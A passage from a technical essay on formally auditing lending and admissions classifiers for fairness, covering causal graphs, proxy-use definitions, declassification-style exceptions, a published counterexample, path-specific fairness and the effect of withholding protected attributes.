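If the graph is correct, the restricted rule is sound, because blocked paths imply conditional independence. The difficulty is deciding what the graph describes. If the arrows into "loan" describe the classifier, an auditor who leaves out the arrow from marital status has assumed that the classifier doesn't use it, which is a large part of what the audit was meant to establish. If they instead describe the world, such as what makes people repay, the graph may not match the classifier. Part II acknowledges that the classifier doesn't use the graph to reach its answers, and it may use marital status whether or not marital status affects repayment.

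Suppose the classifier in the worked example gives married applicants a 70% chance. The derivation above still gives 60%, but the calculus also accepts the classifier's outputs as axioms, so an auditor can now prove both 60% and 70% for the same person. This contradiction shows that the graph doesn't fit the classifier.

The auditor can also test the rule by querying the classifier with and without the attribute and comparing the answers. Two queries settle one case, so the rule saves work only on cases nobody has queried, where the conclusion depends on the graph. A random sample can make the graph more credible. If 3,000 randomly chosen descriptions produce no mismatch, then at 95% confidence the rule fails for fewer than one in 1,000 descriptions drawn the same way.

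The table of women and men shows how a plausible method can produce a wrong graph. Neither sex nor age alone is related to the outcome, so a search program that removes the arrow between any two unrelated variables would remove both arrows into the outcome. Weakening could then add "woman" and "younger" to the overall rate and keep it at 79%, though the rate for younger women is 90%. With the correct arrows in place, the first condition would block both additions.

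Graphs learned from real data can also be unstable. In *On the Correlation between Individual Fairness and Predictive Accuracy in Probabilistic Models*, Antonucci, Rossetto and Duvnjak (2025) learned ten graphs for each of 14 datasets, holding back a different tenth of the data each time. They counted the graphs in which the protected attributes become irrelevant once all the other features are known. The weakening rule would apply to a complete record in those graphs.

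| Datasets | Graphs in which the attributes are irrelevant |
|---|---|
| Eight, including German credit | 10 of 10 |
| Bank marketing | 5 of 10 |
| COMPAS, violent reoffending | 3 of 10 |
| COMPAS, any reoffending | 1 of 10 |
| Law students | 1 of 10 |
| Two on census income | 0 of 10 |

For the bank data, whether an auditor could prove the attributes irrelevant depended on which tenth of the records was missing. The agreement in the top row may also be less reliable than it appears, because that row includes all four datasets with fewer than 2,000 records, where a search can easily miss a weak link. However, it also includes four large datasets.

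An auditor who has the code can avoid part of the problem by proving non-interference for c2. The proof shows that the program doesn't use the group, so the graph needs no arrow from group to decision. Every path from group to decision then goes through the score, and knowing the score blocks them all. Weakening is therefore allowed without any claim about society. If the score is unknown, those paths stay open unless group and score are unrelated. So the form of a program can license ignoring the attribute for people whose other inputs are known, but for a whole population, a proof rule can only derive independence from an independence that somebody has already assumed or measured.

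### BRIO and its thresholds

Neither part of the work on causal labels describes software that applies the causal rule. The group at the University of Milan has built a tool called BRIO, based on the earlier calculus. *Evaluating AI fairness in credit scoring with the BRIO tool* (Coraglia, Genco and colleagues, 2024) describes how BRIO compares a classifier's outputs directly. It computes the distance between two groups' outcomes and raises an alert if that distance exceeds a threshold. It can then repeat the comparison within subgroups, such as people with the same education, to see whether some other feature explains the gap.

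Coraglia and colleagues tried it on a scoring model for the German credit data. In the data, women defaulted more often than men, and younger borrowers more often than older ones. The model's scores exaggerated both differences but narrowed the one between foreign and domestic workers.

BRIO needs no causal graph, so it can't go wrong through a missing arrow. But its results cover only the people in the file.

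The threshold needs as much care as a graph would. In an example from Primiero and D'Asaro (2022), *Proof-checking bias in labeling methods*, a third of the reference population is male. With their threshold of 0.2, a classifier counts as unbiased if it labels anywhere from 11% to 59% of people as male. They list finding less arbitrary thresholds as future work. BRIO compares groups with a different measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 to 1. The divergence between the younger and older women in the table, with rates of 90% and 75%, is about 0.03. An auditor who set a seemingly strict threshold of 0.05 would get no alert about that 15-point gap.

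## Whether use of a proxy can be defined without reading the program

Suppose a town has four postcodes of equal size. Everyone in w1 and w2 is white and everyone in b1 and b2 is black, which is the earlier district example taken to its limit, because a postcode now reveals an applicant's race exactly. A lender there can replace any program that reads race with one that doesn't. Let h(u) be the race that a person's other inputs imply, and define

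f′(u) = f(h(u), u).

Every resident has g = h(u), so f′ gives each of them the same decision as f. If f approves white applicants and refuses black ones, it fails non-interference, but f′ satisfies non-interference because f′ never reads g.

The two programs differ only in their decisions about kinds of people the town doesn't have, such as a black applicant in w1. Such an applicant may arrive next year, and f would refuse them while f′ would approve them. Until then, non-interference distinguishes two programs that make the same decision about everyone in the town. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, quotes Michael Feldman and colleagues, who see no functional difference between using an attribute and using a proxy with the same effect. On that view, proxy discrimination depends only on who gets which decision, and an auditor need not see the code. The opposing view is that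 it depends on the steps by which a program reaches its decisions.

### Four lending programs

In *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues argue for reading the code. They begin with four programs a bank might use in a town like this one. One program also reads a person's interest in taking out a loan. Suppose this interest is high for half the people of each race and low for the other half.

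| Program | Offers a loan to | Non-interference | Equal offer rates | Uses race or a proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit use | white people | fails | no | yes |
| Inferred use | people in w1 and w2 | holds | no | yes |
| No use | people in w1 and b1 | holds | yes | no |
| Masked use | people in w1 and w2 with high interest, and people in b1 and b2 with low interest | holds | yes | yes |

The masked program offers loans to white people who want one and to black people who don't. Half of each race gets an offer, so the rates look fair. The "no use" program reads the postcode, which predicts race perfectly, but groups the postcodes in a way unrelated to race. A ban on every input associated with race would needlessly rule out this program.

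The last column gives Datta and colleagues' own verdict, and neither non-interference nor equal rates matches it. They conclude that an auditor has to look inside the program for an intermediate step that encodes race and affects the decision. Their stronger argument for this is a theorem, since the masked program doesn't quite establish it by itself. Among people with high interest, that program approves every white applicant and no black one, and an auditor could find this from the decisions alone by sorting them by interest, at least when there are few inputs to sort by.

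### Four properties that conflict

Datta and colleagues list four properties that a definition of proxy use should have:

1. *Explicit use.* If a program reads the protected attribute and the attribute can change the decision, the program has proxy use.
2. *Preprocessing.* Suppose a program with proxy use reads an input that its other inputs determine exactly. If we replace that input with a calculation from the others, the program still has proxy use.
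3. *Dummy.* Adding or removing an input that never affects the decision makes no difference.
4. *Independence.* If a program's inputs, taken together, are independent of the protected attribute, it has no proxy use.

Preprocessing turns the replacement argument into a requirement, since it puts f and f′ in the same class. The theorem is that no definition based only on the function and the population has all four properties. A companion paper, *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017), proves it with three yes-or-no variables. The proof is given here with a bank's records as the example.

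Suppose a bank has equal numbers of male and female customers, and half of each group has savings. Its clerks record this in a code y, where 1 means "has savings" on men's files and "no savings" on women's files, and 0 means the opposite. Let x be 1 for customers with savings and 0 for those without, and let z be 0 for men and 1 for women. Then y is 1 exactly when x and z differ, and any two of the three variables are independent.

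1. A program reads y and z and approves when they differ. Changing z alone changes the decision, so by explicit use the program has proxy use of sex.
2. Give the program x as well, and let it ignore x. By the dummy property it still has proxy use.
3. x and z determine y, so replace y with that calculation. By preprocessing the program still has proxy use. It now flips x according to sex and then flips it back, so its result is simply x.
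4. Sex no longer makes any difference, so remove it. By the dummy property the program still has proxy use.
5. The remaining program reads only x, which is independent of sex. By the independence property it has no proxy use, which is a contradiction.

If any one of the properties is dropped, a definition can satisfy the rest. Non-interference satisfies all of them except preprocessing, since it rejects f and accepts f′. Demographic parity satisfies all except explicit use, since it accepts the program in step 1, which approves men and women equally often. A ban on inputs that reveal the attribute satisfies all except the dummy property, since it rejects a program for receiving a postcode it never uses.

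The theorem rules out condemning every influential use of the attribute (explicit use), treating exact stand-ins the same way, and judging a program only by its decisions, all together. The program in step 1 reads sex only to interpret a badly kept file, and it approves exactly the people who have savings. Anyone who finds that harmless can give up explicit use and keep a definition based on decisions, which doesn't require reading the code.

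Datta and colleagues keep all four properties but apply them to the program's text. Under this approach, a program that flips x according to sex and then flips it back counts as different from one that returns x. The proof fails at step 4 because sex still appears in the first program's text.

### Splitting a program in two

Their definition divides a program into a part, p₁, and the rest, p₂, which takes p₁'s result as an extra input. In the masked program, p₁ could be the test "is the postcode w1 or w2?" and p₂ everything else. The program has proxy use if some part's result is strongly associated with the protected attribute and influences the decision.

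For association they use normalised mutual information. Let P be the part's result, and let H stand for uncertainty measured in bits, so that a fair coin has an H of 1. Then

d(P, G) = 1 − [H(P | G) + H(G | P)] / H(P, G).

H(P | G) is the uncertainty left about P once we know the group G, and H(P, G) is the uncertainty about the pair. The measure is 1 if each determines the other and 0 if they are independent.

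For influence, they draw two people at random, with inputs X and X′, and give the first person the second person's result for the part:

ι = Pr[p₂(X, p₁(X)) ≠ p₂(X, p₁(X′))].

In the masked program, the test for w1 or w2 has an association of 1. Swapping in a random person's test result changes the result half the time, and each change reverses the decision, so the influence is 0.5. The test in the "no use" program has the same influence but an association of 0. An auditor sets a threshold for each measure, and a part of the program that reaches both thresholds is a proxy use. The whole program counts as a part, so a big enough gap in offer rates is also a proxy use.

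The association has to run in both directions. Someone's race can be inferred from their postcode, but knowing their race leaves one bit of uncertainty between two postcodes, so the postcode as a whole scores 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. Tschantz finds this odd, because people use a proxy to predict its target and not the other way round. In his example, a gym has separate locker rooms for men and women. A locker's number reveals its user's sex, yet it is a weak proxy under this definition because sex is little help in predicting which locker someone has. Datta and colleagues reply that the proxy is the locker room, not the number from which it can be worked out.

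The two-way measure also makes the thresholds hard to set. Datta and colleagues' search counts a bare input as a part of the program, and in the "no use" program the bare postcode has an association of 0.5 and an influence of 0.5. With 1,024 postcodes, half of them white and half black, the postcode's association would still be 0.10. A test that is true of 75% of one group and 25% of an equally large second group also has an association of about 0.10, so a threshold low enough to flag that test would flag the "no use" program too.

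### Search, repair and judgement

The search goes through every expression in the program and computes the two measures from data that include people's race or sex. It reports every part that meets the definition and no others. The number of parts grows roughly with the size of a decision tree, but doubles with each input added to a linear model. With so many parts, some will look associated with race by chance, so Datta and colleagues check their findings on data they held back.

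To repair a program, the method replaces the offending part, or an expression close to it, with a constant. It picks the replacement that reduces accuracy the least and then searches again. The process always ends because each repair makes the program smaller. In the masked program, it could replace the postcode test with "true", and the bank would then offer loans to everyone with high interest.

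A person decides which proxies need repair. Joblessness may be associated with sex, for instance, but a lender has an obvious reason to ask about it. American law doesn't treat a hairstyle as a proxy even when it is closely tied to race. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* documents how courts, scholars, governments and companies define a racial proxy in different ways, each with its own assumptions about race. The search gives these groups a particular line of the program and two numbers to argue about.

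Datta and colleagues tried the method on decision trees that they had trained without the protected attribute. These are some of the parts they found in the two papers:

| Data | The tree predicts | Protected attribute | Part associated with it | Their judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US census, about 48,000 people | high income | gender | relationship status, which can be "husband" or "wife" | unacceptable |
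| Indonesian survey, 1987 | use of contraception | religion | low education | potentially concerning |
| Portuguese pupils, about 700 records | poor grades | alcohol use | little time spent studying | acceptable |
| Japanese credit, 125 people | credit decisions | gender | joblessness | excusable |

The repair kept the census tree's test of relationship status but replaced a test of education further down, which made relationship status matter less to the result.

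When they protected marital status instead, they first removed relationship status, which nearly duplicated it. The retrained tree contained a new proxy, a test for people of one sex aged 31 or under with a capital loss of at most $1,882.50. Its association and influence were both about 0.1. An auditor would be unlikely to guess that combination from a list of inputs, which is good evidence that searching the program is useful.

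The evidence from small datasets is weaker. One such dataset came from *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a case about promotion exams for 118 firefighters in New Haven. The promotion rule as a whole had an association of 0.044 with minority status, while its branches for lieutenants and captains had associations of 0.051 and 0.060. Datta and colleagues think this difference shows what the case was about, but with so few people it could easily be due to chance. The joblessness test in the Japanese data scored only 0.020.

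To measure how many predictions repair changes, Datta and colleagues hid a tree that predicts alcohol use at random positions inside a tree that predicts grades. Their search found the hidden tree every time, as their completeness theorem guarantees. They then repaired the combined tree with both thresholds at 0.01. The share of pupils whose prediction stayed the same fell linearly as the hidden proxy's influence rose, so removing weak proxies changed few predictions. This share measures agreement with the unrepaired tree, not accuracy.

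### The same decisions, written differently

A definition that depends on the text can change its verdict when someone rewrites the program. Here is the masked program:

```
if postcode is w1 or w2:  approve when interest is high
otherwise:                approve when interest is low
```

And here it is with one postcode tested at a time:

```
if postcode is w1:        approve when interest is high
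else if postcode is w2:   approve when interest is high
otherwise:                approve when interest is low
```

The two versions agree on every input. The short one contains a test with an association of 1. In the long one, the strongest part is the postcode itself, at 0.5, and each test of a single postcode scores about 0.21. The larger parts score 0 because they all end in a question about interest, which is equally common in both races. If we spread the town over 1,024 postcodes and write the long version out in full, no part of it scores above 0.10. With a threshold of 0.2, the short version then fails and the long one passes.

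Datta and colleagues assume that the program's owner isn't trying to evade the search, but a learning algorithm that can test only one postcode at each branch will produce the long version without anyone intending it.

The search can just as easily make the opposite error and flag a program in which race has no effect on the outcome. For example, a program can work out an applicant's race from the postcode, flip its decision accordingly and then flip it back. The two flips cancel out, but the search flags the program because changing either flip alone would reverse the decision.

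We could define proxy use by considering all the ways to write a function, but the two obvious definitions both disagree with the table of four programs. Under the first, a function has proxy use if *some* program for it contains a perfect proxy. That covers every function that receives the postcode, since we can always add a pair of flips. The second requires *every* program for the function to contain a perfect proxy, which excludes the masked function because its long version has no part that matches race exactly.

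The order of addition in a linear model doesn't affect its output, but it does affect which parts the program contains. For example, (a + b) + c contains a + b but not a + c. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, 2018) removes this dependence by counting as a part any sum that includes some fraction, from none to all, of each term in the model. The parts then depend only on the model's coefficients. A part's association is its squared correlation with the protected attribute, and its influence is its variance divided by the variance of the model's output. An optimisation method searches the infinitely many parts in under a second.

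They tested it on a model that predicts violent crime rates in 1,994 American communities from 90 inputs, with the difference between the black and white shares of the population as the protected attribute. The single input most closely tied to race had an association of 0.73. A combination of 58 inputs reached 0.85, with an influence of 0.34, so checking inputs one at a time would have understated the problem. A similar model of the score that Chicago's police used to predict involvement in shootings had only weak proxies for race.

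This removes the dependence on how someone writes the sum, but only because a linear model has a standard form. If one input is an exact copy of another, the standard form isn't enough, because two models with different coefficients can then make identical predictions about everyone.

Another approach defines a proxy by the reason a program uses an input. Tschantz describes the view of Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz that a proxy must be useful *because* of its link with the protected attribute. One test is to train a model with and without the attribute and see whether it relies less on the suspected proxy when it has the attribute. Tschantz shows how this test can mislead. Ridge regression, a common training method, gives two identical inputs a weight of about 0.5 each, but gives either one a weight of 1 if it is alone. The test would then classify each as a proxy for the other.

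### Race inside a neural network

A neural network has no expression such as "postcode is w1 or w2". It can spread the same information over hundreds of units, none of them strongly associated with race. Datta and colleagues could write a network as a program in their language, but the program would be far too large to search, and they left deep learning to future work.

Later researchers search the network's internal activity instead. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) studied two small language models, Google's Gemma 2B and Meta's LLaMA 3.2 3B. The models decided whether to admit invented university applicants, each described by grades, activities, recommendation letters and a name that suggested a race. Gemma admitted 62% of applicants with white names and about 50% of those with black names, and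 its bias got worse when the prompt told it not to discriminate.

At each layer, Gemma represents the text so far as a list of 2,048 numbers. Nguyen and Tan looked for a subspace, spanned by 500 independent directions, that encodes race in these lists. They took two applicants, copied the contents of the subspace from one applicant's list to the other's, and adjusted the subspace until Gemma decided as if only the name had changed. At the best layer, this worked in up to 85% of test cases. The method resembles the swap in Datta and colleagues' influence measure, with a subspace in place of a line of code.

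They then replaced each applicant's contents with the average over all races. Their bias score, which runs from 0 to 50, measures how much decisions vary when only the race suggested by the name changes.

| Gemma's task | Bias before | After averaging | After deleting the subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 13.5 | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| Hiring | 8.6 | 5.3 | 0, because it refused everyone |

Averaging changed overall acceptance rates by five points or less. This is good evidence that the subspace encodes race and that Gemma uses it. Deletion is a cruder test because deleting 500 random directions also made Gemma refuse everyone.

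The subspace was much less reliable in other settings. The subspace from admissions also reduced bias in hiring, but when Nguyen and Tan presented the same admissions facts as a bulleted list, averaging cut the acceptance rate from about 41% to 4%. An auditor who tested the repair only on the original format would have missed this failure.

Studies like this one look for an algorithm inside a network by mapping the network's activity onto the algorithm's steps, and most allow only linear maps. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that without such a limit, and under assumptions they consider reasonable, any network can be mapped onto any algorithm. An auditor with unlimited maps could therefore find a step that computes race in a network that makes no use of it. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex the maps may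 be. As with the two versions of the masked program, the verdict depends on which parts the auditor counts.

### Testing whether a verdict survives a rewrite

Experiments could show how much this dependence matters in practice. Researchers could write the same decisions as many different programs and run the search on each. They could produce some of the programs by automatic rewriting and others by retraining from different random starts, which would give programs that agree on nearly all cases. If the search kept finding the same proxies, an auditor could treat them as facts about the decisions. If the results varied as much as they do for the masked program, an auditor could conclude little from a report that found no proxies.

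For networks, the researchers would have to fix the permitted maps in advance. They would then check whether a subspace found with one kind of prompt predicts what happens with other kinds, and compare it with random subspaces of the same size. Gemma's admissions subspace failed such a test when the format changed.

No experiment can determine whether f and f′ are equally wrong. Tschantz reports that some legal scholars care mainly about the outcomes for the protected group, which are identical for f and f′. Others hold that an employer may not do indirectly what the law forbids it to do directly, so the reason for using the postcode matters. He concludes that "proxy discrimination" covers several related concerns and has no single correct definition.

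## Whether justified exceptions can be written into the guarantee

Non-interference forbids every use of the protected attribute that changes a decision, however good the reason. But a lender may consider age because it wants borrowers to finish repaying before they retire, and an employer may pay a benefit to staff with a disability. An auditor who accepts such reasons needs a weaker property that allows these uses and still rules out others.

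### Why a password checker has to leak

Security researchers met this problem first. A password checker takes the stored password as a high input and the user's guess as a low one, and it must tell the user whether they match. For a given guess, the answer depends on the password, so the program fails non-interference. Even a rejected guess rules out one password. Teuber and Beckert calculate that, with three equally likely passwords, one attempt raises an attacker's chance of naming the right one from 1/3 to 2/3.

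Declassification is the deliberate release of part of a secret. *Declassification*, by Sabelfeld and Sands, sorts the many definitions of the term by four questions. The last column applies each question to a lender.

| Question | In security | For a lender |
|---|---|---|
| What does the program release? | four digits of a card number | whether an applicant is over sixty, but not the exact age |
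| Who controls the release? | the owner of the data | the lender, not a broker who earns a commission |
| Where in the system does it happen? | in one trusted component | in the code that sets the repayment period |
| When may it happen? | after the customer has paid | after the ordinary credit check |

A policy that covers only one of these questions can leave a gap. Suppose a policy lets a shop log four digits of a card number at each purchase but doesn't specify who picks the digits. An attacker who can pick them will choose different ones each time and soon have the whole number.

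Teuber and Beckert's exceptions for fairness govern what information the program may release. In security, such a rule sorts secrets into classes and requires the same output for all secrets in the same class. Ordinary non-interference puts every secret in a single class. A rule that lets a program reveal only whether a secret number is odd or even puts all odd numbers in one class and all even numbers in another.

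### Loans near retirement

Teuber and Beckert call their version restricted information flow. A function R assigns every combination of g and u to a category, and the classifier f must satisfy, for all g₁, g₂ and u,

if R(g₁, u) = R(g₂, u), then f(g₁, u) = f(g₂, u).

Their example, c3, requires a score of at least 8 from applicants over sixty and at least 6 from everyone else. The "near retirement" category holds applicants over sixty with a score of 6 or 7, and the "ordinary" category holds all other applicants. At scores of 6 and 7, c3 refuses everyone near retirement and approves everyone in the ordinary category. At any other score, applicants of all ages are in the ordinary category and get the same decision. So c3 satisfies the condition, and KeY can prove it. Of the 450 comparisons between two groups at the same score, the exception removes exactly the 48 that c3 fails.

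A programmer can also write the exception into the code:

```
near := declassify(group >= 6 and 6 <= score <= 7)
d := (score >= 6) and not near
```

This computes the same function as c3. The word "declassify" gives the result a low label, so the typing rules accept the second line. Sabelfeld and Sands warn that one definition takes its policy from all such expressions in the program, including those in branches that never run, so a declassification in dead code can allow a leak elsewhere. An auditor can avoid this by taking the exception from a separate document.

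Conditional information flow, a looser variant, requires equal treatment only among people who do not meet a stated condition, here being near retirement. The program may treat people who do meet it differently from one another. If the lender changed c3 to require a score of 8 only from people over eighty, a 65-year-old with a score of 6 would get the loan and an 85-year-old with the same score would not. The program would satisfy the conditional version but not the restricted one, which puts both applicants in the same category and so requires the same decision for both.

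Neither version limits which age group the difference may favour. A program that approves only people over sixty at scores of 6 and 7 satisfies restricted information flow with the same R, although the argument about retirement gives no reason to favour older borrowers. The direction does not matter when the aim is to keep age secret, because both programs reveal the same fact about it.

It is also easy to choose an R that lets any program pass. If R is the program's own decision, the condition requires only that people with equal decisions get equal decisions. The choice of R therefore needs an independent justification, as does the measure m in the distance form of individual fairness.

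### Favier's counterexample

Teuber and Beckert originally claimed that restricted information flow also guarantees equal approval rates within each category if G and U are independent. This would have extended their earlier lemma about demographic parity. Marco Favier found a counterexample, which they published in a corrigendum.

The example has two groups, A and B, and one other input, u, which is true or false. All four combinations of group and u are equally likely, so group and u are independent. The program returns u in category 0 and the opposite of u in category 1, and an output of "true" means approval.

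| Group | u | Category | Program returns | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | true | 0 | u | approve |
| A | false | 1 | not u | approve |
| B | true | 1 | not u | refuse |
| B | false | 0 | u | refuse |

Restricted information flow compares A with B at the same u. When u is true, A is in category 0 and B is in category 1, so the condition doesn't require equal treatment. When u is false, the categories are swapped, and again it doesn't. The program therefore passes, even though it approves everyone from A and refuses everyone from B in both categories.

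Teuber and Beckert now ask readers to disregard their section on restricted information flow, the appendix on the conditional version, and a closing example about salaries. The conference proceedings version of their paper still has the original claim and no correction.

The retirement example fails as well. Suppose that all ten scores are equally common at every age. In the ordinary category, the programs approve these shares:

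| Program | Under sixty | Over sixty |
|---|---|---|
| c3 | 5 of 10 scores (50%) | 3 of 8 scores (37.5%) |
| c2 | 3 of 10 scores (30%) | 3 of 8 scores (37.5%) |

c2 never uses age, but its rates differ too. The gap comes from the category, which contains younger applicants with any score but no older applicants with a score of 6 or 7.

### Which categories are safe

The category depends on both g and u, which makes it a collider, like the university place in the earlier example. Age and score are unrelated among all applicants, but an ordinary applicant over sixty cannot have a score of 6 or 7. Medical studies that select their participants can have the same problem, as *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* explains.

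The error in the proof follows from this. Write U_r(g) for the values of u that put group g in category r. With G and U independent, the rate at which members of g in that category receive decision d is

Pr[U is in U_r(g) and f(g, U) = d] / Pr[U is in U_r(g)].

Under restricted information flow, we can replace g₁ with g₂ inside f, as in the earlier lemma. But U_r(g₁) and U_r(g₂) may be different sets, in which case the two rates can differ.

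The claim that rates within a category are equal becomes true if every group that appears in the category appears with the same values of u, because the numerators and denominators then match. If the values differ, some value u* puts members of g₁ in the category but not members of g₂. A program that approves only people with u* satisfies full non-interference, but within this category it approves some members of g₁ and none of g₂. So, if every value of u occurs, the claim holds for all programs exactly when the groups in each category have the same set of u values.

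| How R sorts applicants | Equal rates guaranteed? | What the exception allows |
|---|---|---|
| by score alone | yes | nothing, since it amounts to full non-interference |
| by whether they are over sixty | yes | any difference between the two age ranges, at any score |
| near retirement, or ordinary | no | a difference at scores 6 and 7 |
| near retirement, under sixty with a score of 6 or 7, or any other score | yes | a difference at scores 6 and 7 |

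The last row fixes the retirement example by splitting the ordinary category in two. Everyone with a score other than 6 or 7 now shares a category, and c3 approves three eighths of them at every age. The split changes only the categories in which the auditor compares rates. A program still has to satisfy the same condition, because at each score the same people are compared with one another.

Favier's program cannot be repaired this way. The two groups are in different categories at every u, so no safe category can contain both, and the auditor would see at once that the guarantee does not apply to any pair of people.

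The withdrawn salary example, however, is sound. In this example, an employer pays a fixed benefit to anyone with a disability, a current pregnancy or a recent hospital stay, and the program must not distinguish between the three reasons. Eligibility depends only on protected attributes, so the equal-rates claim holds if those attributes are independent of the other inputs. In real data they may well not be, since illness can affect experience and hours worked.

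### Exceptions along causal paths

An exception can also allow the attribute to affect the decision along a particular path. In the 1970s, Berkeley's graduate programs rejected women more often than men, partly because women were more likely to apply to departments with low admission rates. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, treat gender's effect through choice of department as fair. Their definition requires the decision to stay the same when the attribute changes along only the unfair paths. If every path counts as unfair, this becomes ordinary counterfactual fairness, as *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) notes.

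Chiappa and Gillam build a classifier that meets the definition by correcting the affected features instead of discarding them. In a linear model, they estimate how much the attribute has changed a feature along unfair paths and subtract that amount. The classifier can still use the rest of the feature, including what is particular to the applicant.

Teuber and Beckert apply the idea to their causal loan model, in which age affects the district and the score is income plus district. To treat the path through the district as fair, they make the district an extra low input, so that it stays the same when the group changes. The classifier c2 then makes the same decision for any group, and its fairness spread is 0.

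c3 changes its decision with age whenever the score is 6 or 7. Each age range has seven possible districts and ten incomes, or 70 combinations. The score is 6 or 7 in 14 of them for people over sixty and in 13 for younger people. Four tenths of applicants are over sixty, so the spread is

0.4 × 14/70 + 0.6 × 13/70 ≈ 0.19.

| Program | Spread if the path through district is unfair | Spread if it is allowed |
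|---|---|---|
| c2 | 0.27 | 0 |
| c3 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

Allowing use of the district reverses the ranking of the two programs. The program the lender should use therefore depends on the disputed question of whether the district is a legitimate consideration.

The corrigendum does not change these figures. Teuber and Beckert state that the error does not affect their results on causal models, and they do not withdraw the appendix where they calculate the figures. The calculation above gives the same figures. It compares each applicant with a double who lives in the same district and counts the applicants whose decision would change, without selecting people by a category that depends on their age and score.

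The mistake could return if someone read the result as a claim about approval rates within a district. In Teuber and Beckert's model, c2 approves equal shares of older and younger people in any district where both live, because income is unrelated to age or district. If income also affected where people lived, older residents of a district would tend to have lower incomes than their younger neighbours, because their age would have helped them get there even on a lower income. c2 would then approve a smaller share of them, although its path-specific spread would still be 0.

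With more features, someone has to list the permitted paths carefully. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) lets an analyst name the justified features and exempts every path that passes through at least one of them. In its example, sex affects education, employment and salary, education affects employment and salary, and employment affects salary. Naming education exempts every path from sex to salary that passes through education, including the one that also passes through employment. It doesn't exempt the direct path or the path through employment alone.

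Okanović and colleagues also give a condition under which an analyst can work out the exempt effects from data, given their other assumptions. If a feature is on the list, any direct cause of it that the protected attribute affects must be on the list too. Education alone meets this condition, but employment alone does not, because sex affects education, which affects employment. An analyst who wants to excuse employment but not education needs stronger assumptions.

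*PopResume* (2026), an audit of models that screen résumés, separates the effect of a person's group through job qualifications from its effect through features that merely indicate the group. The two kinds of feature may influence each other, so the size of each effect can depend on which kind the auditor changes first. *PopResume* averages the results from both orders, which is reasonable, but another convention could give a different figure for how much of a gap is job-related.

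### Who decides, and what a certificate should disclose

Sabelfeld and Sands do not address why a program may release a secret, because people have to decide that before anyone writes code. People also have to decide beforehand which exceptions to fairness are justified. Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Humility*, point out that one analyst may treat education as a legitimate qualification while another treats it as a sign of accumulated disadvantage. Better data can show how strongly education affects a decision, but not whether that effect is acceptable.

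According to *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026), path-specific fairness leaves institutions to decide which exceptions are justified. That is a weak safeguard if the institution is the lender being audited. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) warns that a decision maker who chooses the "legitimate" attributes can game the test. Legislators, courts or regulators are better placed to approve an exception, and they should do so before anyone tests the program against it.

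Teuber and Beckert worry that engineers will use a proof as a seal of approval without understanding or publishing its assumptions. They recommend publishing every assumption and limitation so that outsiders can challenge the exceptions. Zanna and colleagues propose "Causal Cards", which record the causal model behind a fairness claim, what that model omits, and whether the claim holds under other models. They ran three methods for learning causal graphs on the same census data, and the paths relevant to fairness appeared in some graphs but were missing or unresolved in others.

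For a program with exceptions, a useful certificate would include:

- the full rule R or the list of exempt paths, with the reason for each exception and the name of whoever approved it
- how many comparisons between groups remain, which is 402 of 450 in the retirement example and none of two in Favier's
- any claim about approval rates, with the categories and the population it covers
- for causal exceptions, the equations and the result without the exemption, so that a lender who reports a spread of 0 for c2 also has to report 0.27

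## Whether withholding the protected attribute is enough

The easiest way to get non-interference is to delete g from the inputs. Even a dense neural network then satisfies the property without a verifier, and an outsider can confirm the deletion by reading the list of inputs. Deleting g also rules out the crudest kind of discrimination, a penalty the program applies to one group by name.

Deleting the protected attribute leaves the other inputs unchanged, so a program can still approve or refuse applicants by district, which may be a proxy for the group. Deletion also makes auditing harder, because a lender that keeps no record of race or sex can't compare approval rates between groups or search its program for proxies.

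### Learning from biased decisions

Suppose a university trains a model on its reviewers' past decisions, and the reviewers refused a quarter of the women they should have admitted. Let q(u) be the chance that someone with inputs u deserved admission, the same for men and women, and let w(u) be the share of women among applicants with those inputs. The reviewers admitted men with inputs u at a rate of q(u) and women at 0.75 × q(u). A model that never receives the applicant's sex learns the average of the two:

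(1 − w(u)) × q(u) + w(u) × 0.75 × q(u) = q(u) × (1 − 0.25 × w(u)).

The prediction falls as the share of women among people with the same inputs rises. Suppose one field of study has 20% women and another has 80%, every applicant has q(u) = 0.6, and the university admits anyone whose prediction is at least 0.5.

| | Mostly male field | Mostly female field |
|---|---|---|
| Man, if the model reads sex | 0.60, admit | 0.60, admit |
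| Woman, if the model reads sex | 0.45, refuse | 0.45, refuse |
| Anyone, if the model doesn't read sex | 0.57, admit | 0.48, refuse |

With equal numbers of applicants in the two fields, the model that reads sex admits every man and no women. The model without it admits 80% of the men and 20% of the women. Deleting sex removes the difference between a man and a woman in the same field and narrows the overall gap. But the reviewers' bias now falls on everyone in the mostly female field, including the men. A proof of non-interference for the model without sex is still correct, because it covers the finished function and not the labels used to train it.

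If w(u) were the same for everyone, all predictions would shrink by the same factor and the bias between the sexes would disappear. The effect of deleting the attribute therefore depends on how well the remaining inputs predict it. In the US census data, where one column can contain "husband" or "wife", they predict sex very well.

### Experiments with models that never read the attribute

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, added a bias of this kind to real records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science at a large American university. The programme's reviewers had admitted men and women at rates within 1% of each other. Lipton and his colleagues relabelled a quarter of the admitted women as refused, trained a model on half the records with gender withheld, and tested it on the other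 half. The model admitted women at 71.4% of the men's rate.

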